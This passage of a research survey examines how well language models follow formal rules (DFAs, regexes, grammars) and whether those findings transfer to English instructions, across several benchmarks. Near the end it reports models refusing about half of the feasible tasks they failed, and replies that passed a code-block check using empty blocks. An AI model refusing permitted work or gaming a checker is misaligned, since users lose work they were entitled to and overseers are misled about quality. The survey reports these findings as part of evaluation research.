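In the first task, the model saw 30 matching strings of ten letters, followed by the first five letters of a new string. It had to complete the new string with at most five more letters so that the whole string matched. In the second task, the model saw a single sequence of 30 letters. A 1 or a 0 followed each letter except the last, showing whether the DFA would accept the string up to that point. The model had to supply the digit for the last letter.

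The researchers compared the models with n-gram predictors, which take the last n − 1 symbols, find earlier places where the same sequence occurred, and predict the symbol that most often came next. These predictors do not model states. The researchers also ran a program that tried every three-state DFA and kept those that fit the examples.

| Method | Completing a string (%) | Predicting the digit (%) |
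|---|---|---|
| Search through all three-state DFAs | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| 6-gram predictor | 91.7 | 93.5 |
| 4-gram predictor | 89.6 | 91.1 |
| 2-gram predictor | 83.3 | 74.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.8 | 86.9 |
| o3-mini | 81.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-5 | 77.9 | 83.6 |
| Random completion, or the same digit every time | 53.3 | 68.9 |

No language model matched the 4-gram predictor on either task. The researchers conclude that models cannot infer even simple new languages well from examples. One of the DFAs accepted a string if its letters, read as the numbers 0, 1 and 2, added up to a multiple of three, which requires cyclic counting. Across 1,000 attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never mentioned sums or remainders in its explanations.

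When the prompt explained that a three-state DFA had produced the digits, GPT-5 predicted 96.7% of them correctly, which was as accurate as the search program. The conclusion is therefore too broad for GPT-5, which could infer the rule once the prompt specified what kind of rule it was.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the other task. GPT-5 completed 66.0% of the strings correctly when the prompt described a DFA, but 87.5% when it described a house with three rooms, where each letter was a portal from one room to another. The researchers tested GPT-5 on only 30 DFAs, but the confidence intervals for the two scores do not overlap.

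A more recent test also withholds the rule. In *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, Ozelim and Zenil (2026) showed models the inputs and outputs of a hidden program with at most 13 instructions. In August 2026 they reported that the best models answered 92% of queries correctly and that accuracy rose with model size. The score is not comparable with those for random DFAs, partly because Ozelim and Zenil chose about a quarter of the programs so that an ideal predictor would need no examples.

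The 2025 experiment with random DFAs included a check in which the models did receive the rule, the regex `ab(abc)+`. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-5 labelled all 100 strings correctly, while two versions of GPT-3.5 scored 67% and 82%. But the regex has no union and its language is star-free, so the check did not test cyclic counting.

### Regular languages in tests from 2026

Models scored much lower on two tests published in early 2026, which gave them an explicit description of a regular language. Both tests also required much more than a yes-or-no answer.

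ChomskyBench, which Dong and colleagues published in April 2026, has 24 tasks on regular languages. A model passes a task only if it answers every sub-question correctly. In one published task, from a harder class of languages, the model must simulate a machine on the string `abba` and report the number of steps, the final state and the number of marks of each of two kinds that the machine has made. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each of these four answers right, it would pass about 41% of such tasks.

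| Model | All sub-questions right (%) | Average share right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 41.7 | 58.4 |
| o3 | 33.3 | 61.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33.3 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5 | 25.0 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 29.0 |

With 24 tasks, the difference between o3 and GPT-5 comes down to two tasks.

In tests by Dong and colleagues, GPT-4o passed 12.5% of the regular tasks and 17.2% of the simplest context-free ones, and DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 5.8% and 18.3%. These results do not fit the paper's claim that performance falls steadily from regular languages to more complex classes. The questions asked about a language may therefore matter as much as its class. DeepSeek-V3.1's pass rate on the regular tasks rose to 20.8% when it reasoned at length, as one would expect if writing out the states helps.

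In the other test, the model must produce a whole automaton. Shelat and colleagues used 90 problems from public teaching material and 180 new ones, of which they wrote 60 by hand and derived 120 from random automata. In January 2026 they reported these results for models given no worked example.

| Model | Public problems solved (%) | New problems solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.1-fast | 89.5 | 59.1 |
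| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 85.0 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 84.2 | 20.7 |

Each of the three models answered all 50 factual questions about automata correctly, so they had the relevant knowledge. Shelat and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to memorisation, arguing that the models recalled solutions to the public problems but could not work out new ones.

The new problems are also more complex. Shelat and colleagues classed 74 of the 180 as hard, which for the generated ones means deep nesting and at least 13 states, whereas the public problems include rules like "ends with `ab`". The two languages they use to illustrate their argument also differ in complexity, although they describe them as requiring similar reasoning. In the public problem, the third letter from the end must be an a, and the minimal DFA has 8 states. In the new one, the fourth letter from the end must be an a, no a may come after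 `bb`, and the minimal DFA has 17 states.

Size matters especially under this grading, because one wrong transition usually makes the whole answer wrong. With a two-letter alphabet, a model that got each transition right 98% of the time, independently, would solve 72% of 8-state problems but only 50% of 17-state problems. A fairer test of memorisation would match each public problem with a new one of the same size.

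One model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, recovered part of its loss when prompted to explore four different construction methods, solving 54.0% of the new problems, up from 29.3%. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning lowered the scores of all three models.

A third benchmark from early 2026, *Query4Regex* (Hahn and Han, 2026), tests whether it matters how an instruction is written. Hahn and Han gave open-weight models one or more regexes and asked for a new regex that combined or changed them. For example, a model might have to concatenate `a` and `b` and then apply a star to the result. The correct answer is `(ab)*`, but a model that omits the parentheses would write `ab*`. Hahn and Han gave the same instructions in English and in a small formal notation, and checked the answers by comparing automata.

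With five examples in the prompt, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b got 16.4% right in English and 28.3% in the formal notation. Phi-4-reasoning also did better with the formal notation, getting 29.2% right compared with 17.4% in English, but two models without special training in reasoning did slightly worse with it. Accuracy fell as the number of operations increased. In the formal notation, Phi-4-reasoning got 35.3% right with one operation and 12.9% with three.

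The checking program rejected more than half of the answers as invalid regexes. With the formal notation, the share of valid answers was almost the same for every model, between 42% and 48%, so the required format may have caused some of the failures. Among valid answers, gpt-oss-120b still did much better with the formal notation, by 62.5% to 36.2%.

All the models in these three benchmarks date from 2025 or earlier, so the models of late 2026 may score higher.

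### New grammars in a familiar notation

The boundary between what a model learned in training and what it has to work out in the test is less clear for a prompted model than for RegSet's network, which learned from a known training set. The grammar in a RELIC prompt is almost certainly new to the model, but textbooks and websites explain the standard arrow notation it is written in and the CYK algorithm.

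Petty and colleagues acknowledge this. A good score on RELIC shows that a model can apply a known method to a new grammar, but not that it could work out the method on its own. Researchers also can't separate in-distribution from out-of-distribution tests without knowing the training set. A random grammar with 400 rules is probably unlike anything in the training data, while a small one may closely resemble a textbook exercise.

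Familiarity also affects how to interpret failures. A model may do badly because it cannot apply the rules, or because names like `NT5` and `t30` are unusual. Testing the same grammar with different names would separate these explanations. The story about the house with three rooms is a similar control, and it shows that wording can change scores by more than 20 points.

A stricter control would change what the notation means. A prompt could define writing two expressions side by side as union and `|` as concatenation. `(ab)*` would then match every string of a's and b's, including `aab`, which it does not match under the usual definitions. A model that relied on its memory of regexes would answer "no" for `aab`, and one that followed the prompt would answer "yes". The correct answers would be as easy to compute as before, so an experimenter could build this test from RegSet's existing regexes.

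### Models that can run code

All of these scores come from models that had to work without running code. Many current models can write and run code, which makes most of the tasks trivial. A Python program can check a string against a RegSet regex with one call to the standard regex library, after replacing ε with an empty alternative. Cyclic counting is then no harder than anything else. Dong and colleagues found that ordinary programs solved their tasks in under a millisecond, while o3 took about 21 seconds on average for a task on regular languages and was often wrong.

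A context-free grammar takes slightly more work, but the CYK algorithm fits in a few dozen lines of code. Even searching through all three-state DFAs is feasible, since there are only 78,786. A model that wrote and ran this search would beat every n-gram predictor in the 2025 experiment.

Some models in RELIC may have tried to solve the task by writing a program instead of a derivation. Petty and colleagues included a category for such answers when they asked GPT-5 to classify the responses. The models had no way to run a program, so they still had to predict what it would return.

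Tests without tools therefore measure how reliably a model can carry out many exact steps. With tools, the model still has to copy the grammar correctly, choose a suitable algorithm and notice when the program fails. These are also part of following an instruction, but failures at them have different causes from losing count halfway through a string. Running the same model on the same grammars with and without code would show how many of its errors come from execution and how many from misreading the rules.

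## What carries over to instructions in natural language

Finlayson and colleagues drew four conclusions from RegSet. They expected all instructions, not only regexes, to be harder to follow if they have one of these properties.

| Property of the instruction | Evidence from RegSet |
|---|---|
| It requires cyclic counting | The pass rate was lower for languages that are not star-free |
| It is less precise | The pass rate was lower for large languages |
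| It combines more steps | The pass rate was lower for regexes with six operators |
| It requires a longer memory of earlier steps | Accuracy fell as strings visited more execution states |

Finlayson and colleagues did not test the four hypotheses on natural language. They warn that "findings on synthetic data do not necessarily translate to the real world" and describe checking the hypotheses on ordinary instructions as an open problem. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence from English, although the researchers were studying other questions.

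### A large language is not a vague instruction

The step from large languages to imprecise instructions is the weakest of the four. Finlayson and colleagues reason that a regex matching only a few strings leaves little room for interpretation, but a regex that matches many strings is just as exact. For example, `(a|b)*a` matches every string of a's and b's that ends in a, and there is exactly one right answer for each string. Similarly, "Is this number even?" is precise although the answer is "yes" for infinitely many numbers. "Is this number large?" is vague because some numbers have no definite answer, and RegSet has no instructions of that kind.

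Finlayson and colleagues define imprecision differently in their introduction. An instruction is less precise if it can be carried out correctly in several ways, so that whoever follows it has to make choices and keep track of them. The RegSet measure closest to this definition is ambiguity, the number of parts of a regex that a letter could belong to, and it had no significant effect. The extrapolation therefore relies on language size, which fits the definition less well.

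When the task is to write a text, having many acceptable answers can help. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a preliminary experiment that varied the word limit in 48 writing requests from 50 to 800 words in steps of ten. Qwen3-8B had more trouble writing "around" a given number of words than "at least" or "at most" that number. Far more texts satisfy "at least 400 words" than "around 450 words", so the instruction with more correct answers was easier here. RegSet shows the opposite pattern, probably because its network had to classify any string it received, including near misses, whereas a model writing a text only has to find one acceptable answer.

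*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that includes instructions that really are vague. It gave 14 models conversations in which the user added requirements along the way, and scored only the final reply. On average, the models met 90.6% of the requirements about things like tone, persona or audience, but only 37.5% of exact format requirements, such as putting a keyword at a particular word position. This appears at first to contradict the idea that less precise instructions are harder.

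However, the two figures were measured differently. A program checked the format requirements, while language models judged most of the others. Two judges agreed on 94% to 96% of the items, but judges who each passed a random 90% of items would still agree 82% of the time. Changing the judge moved a model's score by about seven points on average. Vague requirements may be easier to meet, or judges may find it harder to say that a reply has failed them.

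A fair test would phrase the same request both vaguely and exactly, for example "keep it brief" and "use at most 50 words". Several people would judge whether each reply to the vague version was brief enough, and their disagreements would show how vague the request was. Neither RegSet nor the studies of English instructions discussed here make this comparison, so the second extrapolation remains untested.

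### Counting in English

English instructions seldom require cyclic counting. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) includes an exception. Its benchmark has 36 kinds of requirement for short texts, all checked by programs, and one is that the number of words be divisible by a given number. When this was the only requirement, the 15 models tested met it 24% of the time. They produced the right number of sentences or paragraphs essentially every time.

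This is consistent with the first extrapolation, but the models may simply have miscounted their words. An exact word count, which involves no cyclic counting, was also among the hardest requirements. A model that could count words reliably could avoid the cyclic part by choosing a suitable total, such as 48, and writing a text of that length.

Some of the successes may also be luck. About a quarter of texts have a word count divisible by four, so if the divisors were about that size, a model could reach 24% while ignoring the requirement. The pass rate was still 18.3% when prompts had eight or more requirements, while most other pass rates fell much more steeply. A rate that depends mainly on chance should change little as requirements are added.

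Matched questions about the same text would test the extrapolation to natural language more directly. An experimenter could give a model a guest list and ask whether the number of vegetarians is even or whether there are at least three. Both answers depend on the same names, but only the first question requires cyclic counting. For each question, "yes" would need to be the correct answer for half of the lists. Also asking for the exact number would show whether the model got the even-or-odd question wrong because it miscounted.

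### Many requirements at once

The best evidence on combining instructions comes from prompts that contain a list of requirements. Vasileva used between one and 12 at a time. With k requirements, the average model met an individual one with a probability of about

`72.0% × 0.922^(k − 1)`

With eight requirements, this came to about 41%, and the models met all eight in only 5.7% of cases. GPT-5.5, the strongest model, met all the requirements at least half of the time when given up to six. For 12 of the 15 models, the success rate fell below half at three or fewer requirements.

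Xu and colleagues found a similar decline over a shorter range. Their models passed 33.4% of tasks with one format requirement, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) also reports that models become less likely to satisfy a whole prompt as it gets longer. The models in all these studies are older than the leading ones of late 2026, which may be able to follow more instructions at once.

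Results differ on whether adding requirements makes each one harder to meet. In Vasileva's data, the pass rate for each requirement falls by about 8% of its value with every addition. In ComplexIF, it stays between 33.4% and 40.1%. *When Instructions Multiply* found it fairly steady for general writing, but not for some coding rules. When a maximum line length was the only style rule, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99% of the time and Claude 3.5 followed it 97% of the time. With five other rules, those rates fell to 20% and 2%.

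A longer list of requirements is harder to satisfy even if the requirements do not affect one another, because there are more chances to fail. Vasileva concludes that this explains most of the decline, because failures on different requirements are nearly independent. The totals do not quite fit this explanation. If failures were independent and the models had a 41% chance of meeting each requirement, they would meet all eight less than 0.1% of the time, but they actually did so 5.7% of the time. Part of the discrepancy comes from averaging strong and weak models together, but applying the same calculation to each model separately still gives only about 1.5%.

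Some requirements must therefore fail together. Refusals are one likely cause, since GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 refused about half of the possible tasks they failed, and a refusal breaks many requirements at once. Failures also occur together in ComplexIF. Even at an individual pass rate of 40.1%, independent failures would give joint pass rates of 16% for two requirements and 6% for three, both below the actual figures. Xu and colleagues kept only tasks that a strong model had solved within eight attempts, which may have removed combinations that are hard to satisfy together.

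The number of requirements at which models start to fail varies. Vasileva puts the limit of reliable performance at five or six. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop above 15. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes a study that asked models to include 10 to 500 keywords, in which the strongest models held steady at first and then declined more sharply. Including a keyword is much easier than controlling the length of every sentence, so these limits depend partly on the type of requirement. Model size matters too. In *LIFT* (2026), which varied the number of requirements per section of a document, each step up lowered performance by 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and by 5.5% for the much smaller GPT-5 nano.

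### Lists are not procedures

Following a list of requirements is like checking one string against several simple regexes, where a mistake on one doesn't affect the others. In a single regex such as `((a|b)a)*`, however, the star applies to the result of the concatenation, which uses the result of the union, so a network that gets the union wrong will also get the repetition wrong. Vasileva tested only lists and left chained, conditional and nested instructions to later work.

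Moon, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Metric Calculating Benchmark*, come closer to the third extrapolation. They asked models to calculate 33 measures of similarity between two texts by following written procedures, such as splitting the texts into words, counting the shared sequences and combining the counts, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. The instructions average more than 5,000 characters and use the name "NLP score" for every measure, so that a model cannot recall the formula from its name. GPT-4o got 41.0% of the final results right, and the best of the 11 models, QwQ-32B, got 48.0%.

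Long procedures were clearly difficult for these models, which date from early 2025 or before. But the benchmark does not vary the number of steps alone, so it cannot show how much each step adds to the difficulty. Accuracy also depended heavily on the data. On identical procedures, QwQ-32B was right 66.7% of the time with ordinary English sentences and only 18.5% with strings of emoji. The clearest evidence on the effect of the number of operations still comes from Hahn and Han's experiment on combining regexes.

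### Remembering an instruction and keeping track of progress

A model can forget its instruction or lose track of its progress in carrying it out. The fourth extrapolation concerns the second failure, because RegSet's network had access to the regex throughout and only had to work out which state the automaton had reached. Studies of long conversations mostly test whether a model remembers the instruction.

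Studies differ on whether models follow instructions less accurately as a conversation goes on. Xu and colleagues found no decline over conversations of four to ten user turns, and the models met requirements from the first message as often as those from the last. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes results in which accuracy fell from the first turn to the last by more than 11% with one requirement, by more than 38% with several, and by more than 40% when the user introduced several one after another. Conversation length may explain the difference. Xu and colleagues point to SEQUOR, a benchmark with 50-turn conversations in which accuracy does fall.

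In Vasileva's benchmark, a program gave each requirement partial credit as well as a pass or fail, so a text of 48 words when 50 were required scored about 0.96 but failed. Vasileva treats a large gap between the partial score and the pass rate as a sign that models understand a requirement but cannot follow it throughout the text. As prompts grew longer, pass rates tended to fall more for requirements with larger gaps, with a correlation of −0.58 between the gap and the trend in the pass rate.

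The gap is an uncertain measure of memory because it also depends on how the program awards partial credit. For the requirement that a text avoid a certain letter, the gap was 49 points, one of the largest, yet the pass rate with eight or more requirements was still 95% of the rate when this was the only requirement. The amount of memory an automaton needs to check the requirement would have predicted this better. It only has to keep track of whether the letter has appeared, whereas checking for exactly 50 words requires keeping an exact count up to 50.

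This result agrees with the fourth extrapolation, but the result for another requirement does not. To avoid using the same pair of neighbouring words twice, a writer has to remember every pair used so far. Yet this requirement also held up well, keeping 86% of its original pass rate, perhaps because short texts rarely repeat a pair anyway.

Writing things down should help a model track its progress, but the evidence is mixed. Switching on Qwen3.5-27B's reasoning mode raised its pass rate in ComplexIF from 22.3% to 37.6%. Vasileva asked three models to write a plan before the text, and this had no consistent effect. The results may differ because a reasoning model can draft a text, count the words and revise it, whereas a plan contains no finished sentences to check.

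To isolate the effect of memory, an experimenter could write ten-step procedures in which the last step uses the result of either step nine or step one. The calculations would be the same, and only the distance between the result and its use would change.

### Rewording the same request

RegSet cannot measure how much the wording of an instruction matters, but Dong, Zhang and colleagues studied this in English. They wrote nine variants of each of the 541 prompts in IFEval, the test of checkable requests. Three rephrased the prompt, three added a requirement that did not count towards the score, and three changed a detail of the task or the original requirement. They counted how often a model succeeded on the original prompt and all nine of its variants.

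GPT-5, the most reliable of the 46 models, succeeded on 95.9% of the original prompts and on all ten prompts in 78.4% of the groups. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, scored 58.0% and 22.2% on the same two measures.

Any imperfect model will do worse when it has to get all ten prompts right instead of just one. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of getting each prompt right, it would get all ten right in only 66% of the groups. GPT-5 did better than that, so its failures were concentrated on certain tasks. Comparing the kinds of variant is more informative because each kind involves the same number of prompts.

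| GPT-5 had to succeed on the original and | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| three rephrased versions | 90.4 |
| three versions with a changed detail | 88.7 |
| three versions with an extra requirement | 86.5 |

Most of the other models also did best with rephrasing, so what a prompt asks for seems to matter more than how it is worded. This broadly agrees with the results on RegSet, where star-freeness and language size made more difference than most properties of the expression. But RegSet leaves out all roundabout regexes, so wording has less chance to matter there than in English.

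The English equivalent of `a*` and `aa*|(aa)*` would be two prompts with the same set of correct replies. *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* (2026) uses such pairs. "Answer using exactly N words" and "Never use more or fewer than N words" are worded differently, but one program can check the replies to both.

### Do artificial and natural tests rank models alike?

Researchers studying compositional generalisation, the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, have already asked whether artificial tests predict performance on natural language. In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) compared six kinds of model on four datasets. SCAN contains artificial commands, and COGS contains artificial English sentences to translate into logical formulas. GeoQuery and Spider contain questions written by people, which a model must turn into database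 queries. Together, the datasets provided 18 splits, or ways of dividing the data into training and test sets.

Sun and colleagues measured how similarly two splits rank the models, which they call concurrence. They used Kendall's τ, which compares the models two at a time:

`τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs`

A τ of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The last column below converts τ into a percentage, ignoring ties.

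| Comparison | Average concurrence | Model pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| A split with itself, after retraining | 0.76 | 88% |
| Two natural splits | 0.54 | 77% |
| Two artificial splits | 0.22 | 61% |
| An artificial split and a natural one | 0.19 | about 60% |

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the study's threshold for high concurrence. For example, two pre-trained models, T5 and BART, scored similarly on the ordinary split of GeoQuery (92.5% and 89.2%) but very differently on the SCAN test with new combinations of "jump" (95.0% and 0.4%).

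The low figure for artificial data mostly reflects SCAN, which supplied eight of the ten artificial splits. The two natural datasets also share a task, turning questions into database queries, so their better agreement may not be due to natural language. When test sentences were longer than those in training, GeoQuery agreed better with COGS (0.54) than with Spider (0.23), while SCAN agreed with none of the others. The choice of dataset seems to matter more than whether people or a program wrote it.

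Familiar words also affected the rankings. When Sun and colleagues replaced some of the words with invented ones, the pre-trained models' scores dropped sharply, but the scores of models trained from scratch did not. The pre-trained models had probably benefited from knowing the words, as well as from any skill at combining them.

Success on artificial data may also mean little if the method is too specialised. Sun and colleagues excluded some architectures that score highly on SCAN from their comparison, including one that Shaw and colleagues introduced in 2021, because they considered them too narrow in scope. They also cite Shaw and colleagues' point that success on artificial data may not transfer to more realistic data. A standard regex library is an extreme example, because it would label every string in RegSet correctly but cannot follow instructions in English.

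### Why a high correlation can mislead

If the scores on two benchmarks did rise and fall together across models, the two would not necessarily test the same skill. Larger and better-trained models tend to do better at almost everything. Suppose that a model's score on each of two tests is the sum of its general ability and a skill needed only for that test, and that the two skills are unrelated. If general ability has variance G across the models and each skill has variance S, the correlation between the tests is

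`G / (G + S)`

If G is nine times as large as S, the correlation is 0.9, although the tests have nothing in common except general ability.

ComplexIF's tests of exact format and of matters such as tone seem to require different skills, but their rankings of the 14 models correlate at 0.92, perhaps because both depend on general ability. General ability may also explain the correlation between RELIC and IFEval, since RELIC results correlated with scores on more general tests.

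The choice of models can therefore raise or lower a correlation, because a group that ranges from very weak to very strong models makes G large. Comparing models of similar general ability would reduce the problem, but a training experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could train copies of one model on regexes, on an unrelated formal task or on neither, and then test all of them on English instructions. If only the regex training helped, the two kinds of instruction would have to share something more specific than general ability. Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment of this form when they mixed everyday instructions into programming data, but it did not involve regexes.

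### Finding causes instead of ranking models

Defenders of artificial tests can reply that the tests are not meant to predict rankings. Finlayson and colleagues wanted to know which properties make an instruction hard, and a property can make instructions harder without changing how models rank. If cyclic counting lowered every model's score by ten points, the order of the models would stay the same. Low concurrence is therefore not evidence against the four extrapolations.

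Artificial data can help researchers find causes, as work on word order shows. Real languages differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of one rule. In *Which Word Orders Facilitate Length Generalization in LMs?*, El-Naggar, Kuribayashi and Briscoe (2025) created 96 artificial languages that differ only in rules such as whether the verb comes before the object. Models trained on short sentences generally performed better on longer ones when the word order was common among human languages. The researchers could thus compare their results with evidence from outside their artificial data, namely how often each word order occurs in real languages.

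The reply is strong, but it holds only if the artificial experiment isolates a cause, and RegSet mostly compares groups of regexes that differ in several ways. A cause found in an artificial setting may also matter little elsewhere. Even if cyclic counting is hard in English, it will cause few failures if users rarely ask for it. Only an English experiment that changes the same property, such as the questions about the guest list, can show whether the cause also operates in English.

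### What a regex leaves out

Some difficulties of ordinary instructions have no counterpart in RegSet. English can be ambiguous about which words belong together. In "Bring red pens or pencils", it is unclear whether the pencils must be red, whereas under the rules of regex syntax `ab|c` matches `ab` and `c`. Many requests also depend on knowledge of the world. Choosing a restaurant for a vegan requires knowing what vegans eat, but matching a string requires knowing only what the symbols mean.

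People also give instructions that conflict. If a string has to match both `a` and `b`, the correct answer is that no string does. A writer who must avoid the letter e and include the word "telephone" has to break one rule, refuse, or ask for clarification. Vasileva wrote 444 impossible prompts to test models. When a required word contained a forbidden letter, the models included the word 73% of the time and never avoided the letter. Which rule a model should break depends on what the user cares about most.

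In open-ended tasks, a reply can follow the rules and still be a bad answer. *Instruction Capacity* reports that adding a format requirement lowered one model's accuracy on school arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. A program that checked only the format would not have detected this drop. RegSet avoids this problem because the label is the whole answer.

A regex also has no purpose beyond what it literally specifies. Vasileva found that 82.4% of the replies that passed an automated check for code blocks contained blocks with no code in them, which is probably not what a user would have wanted.
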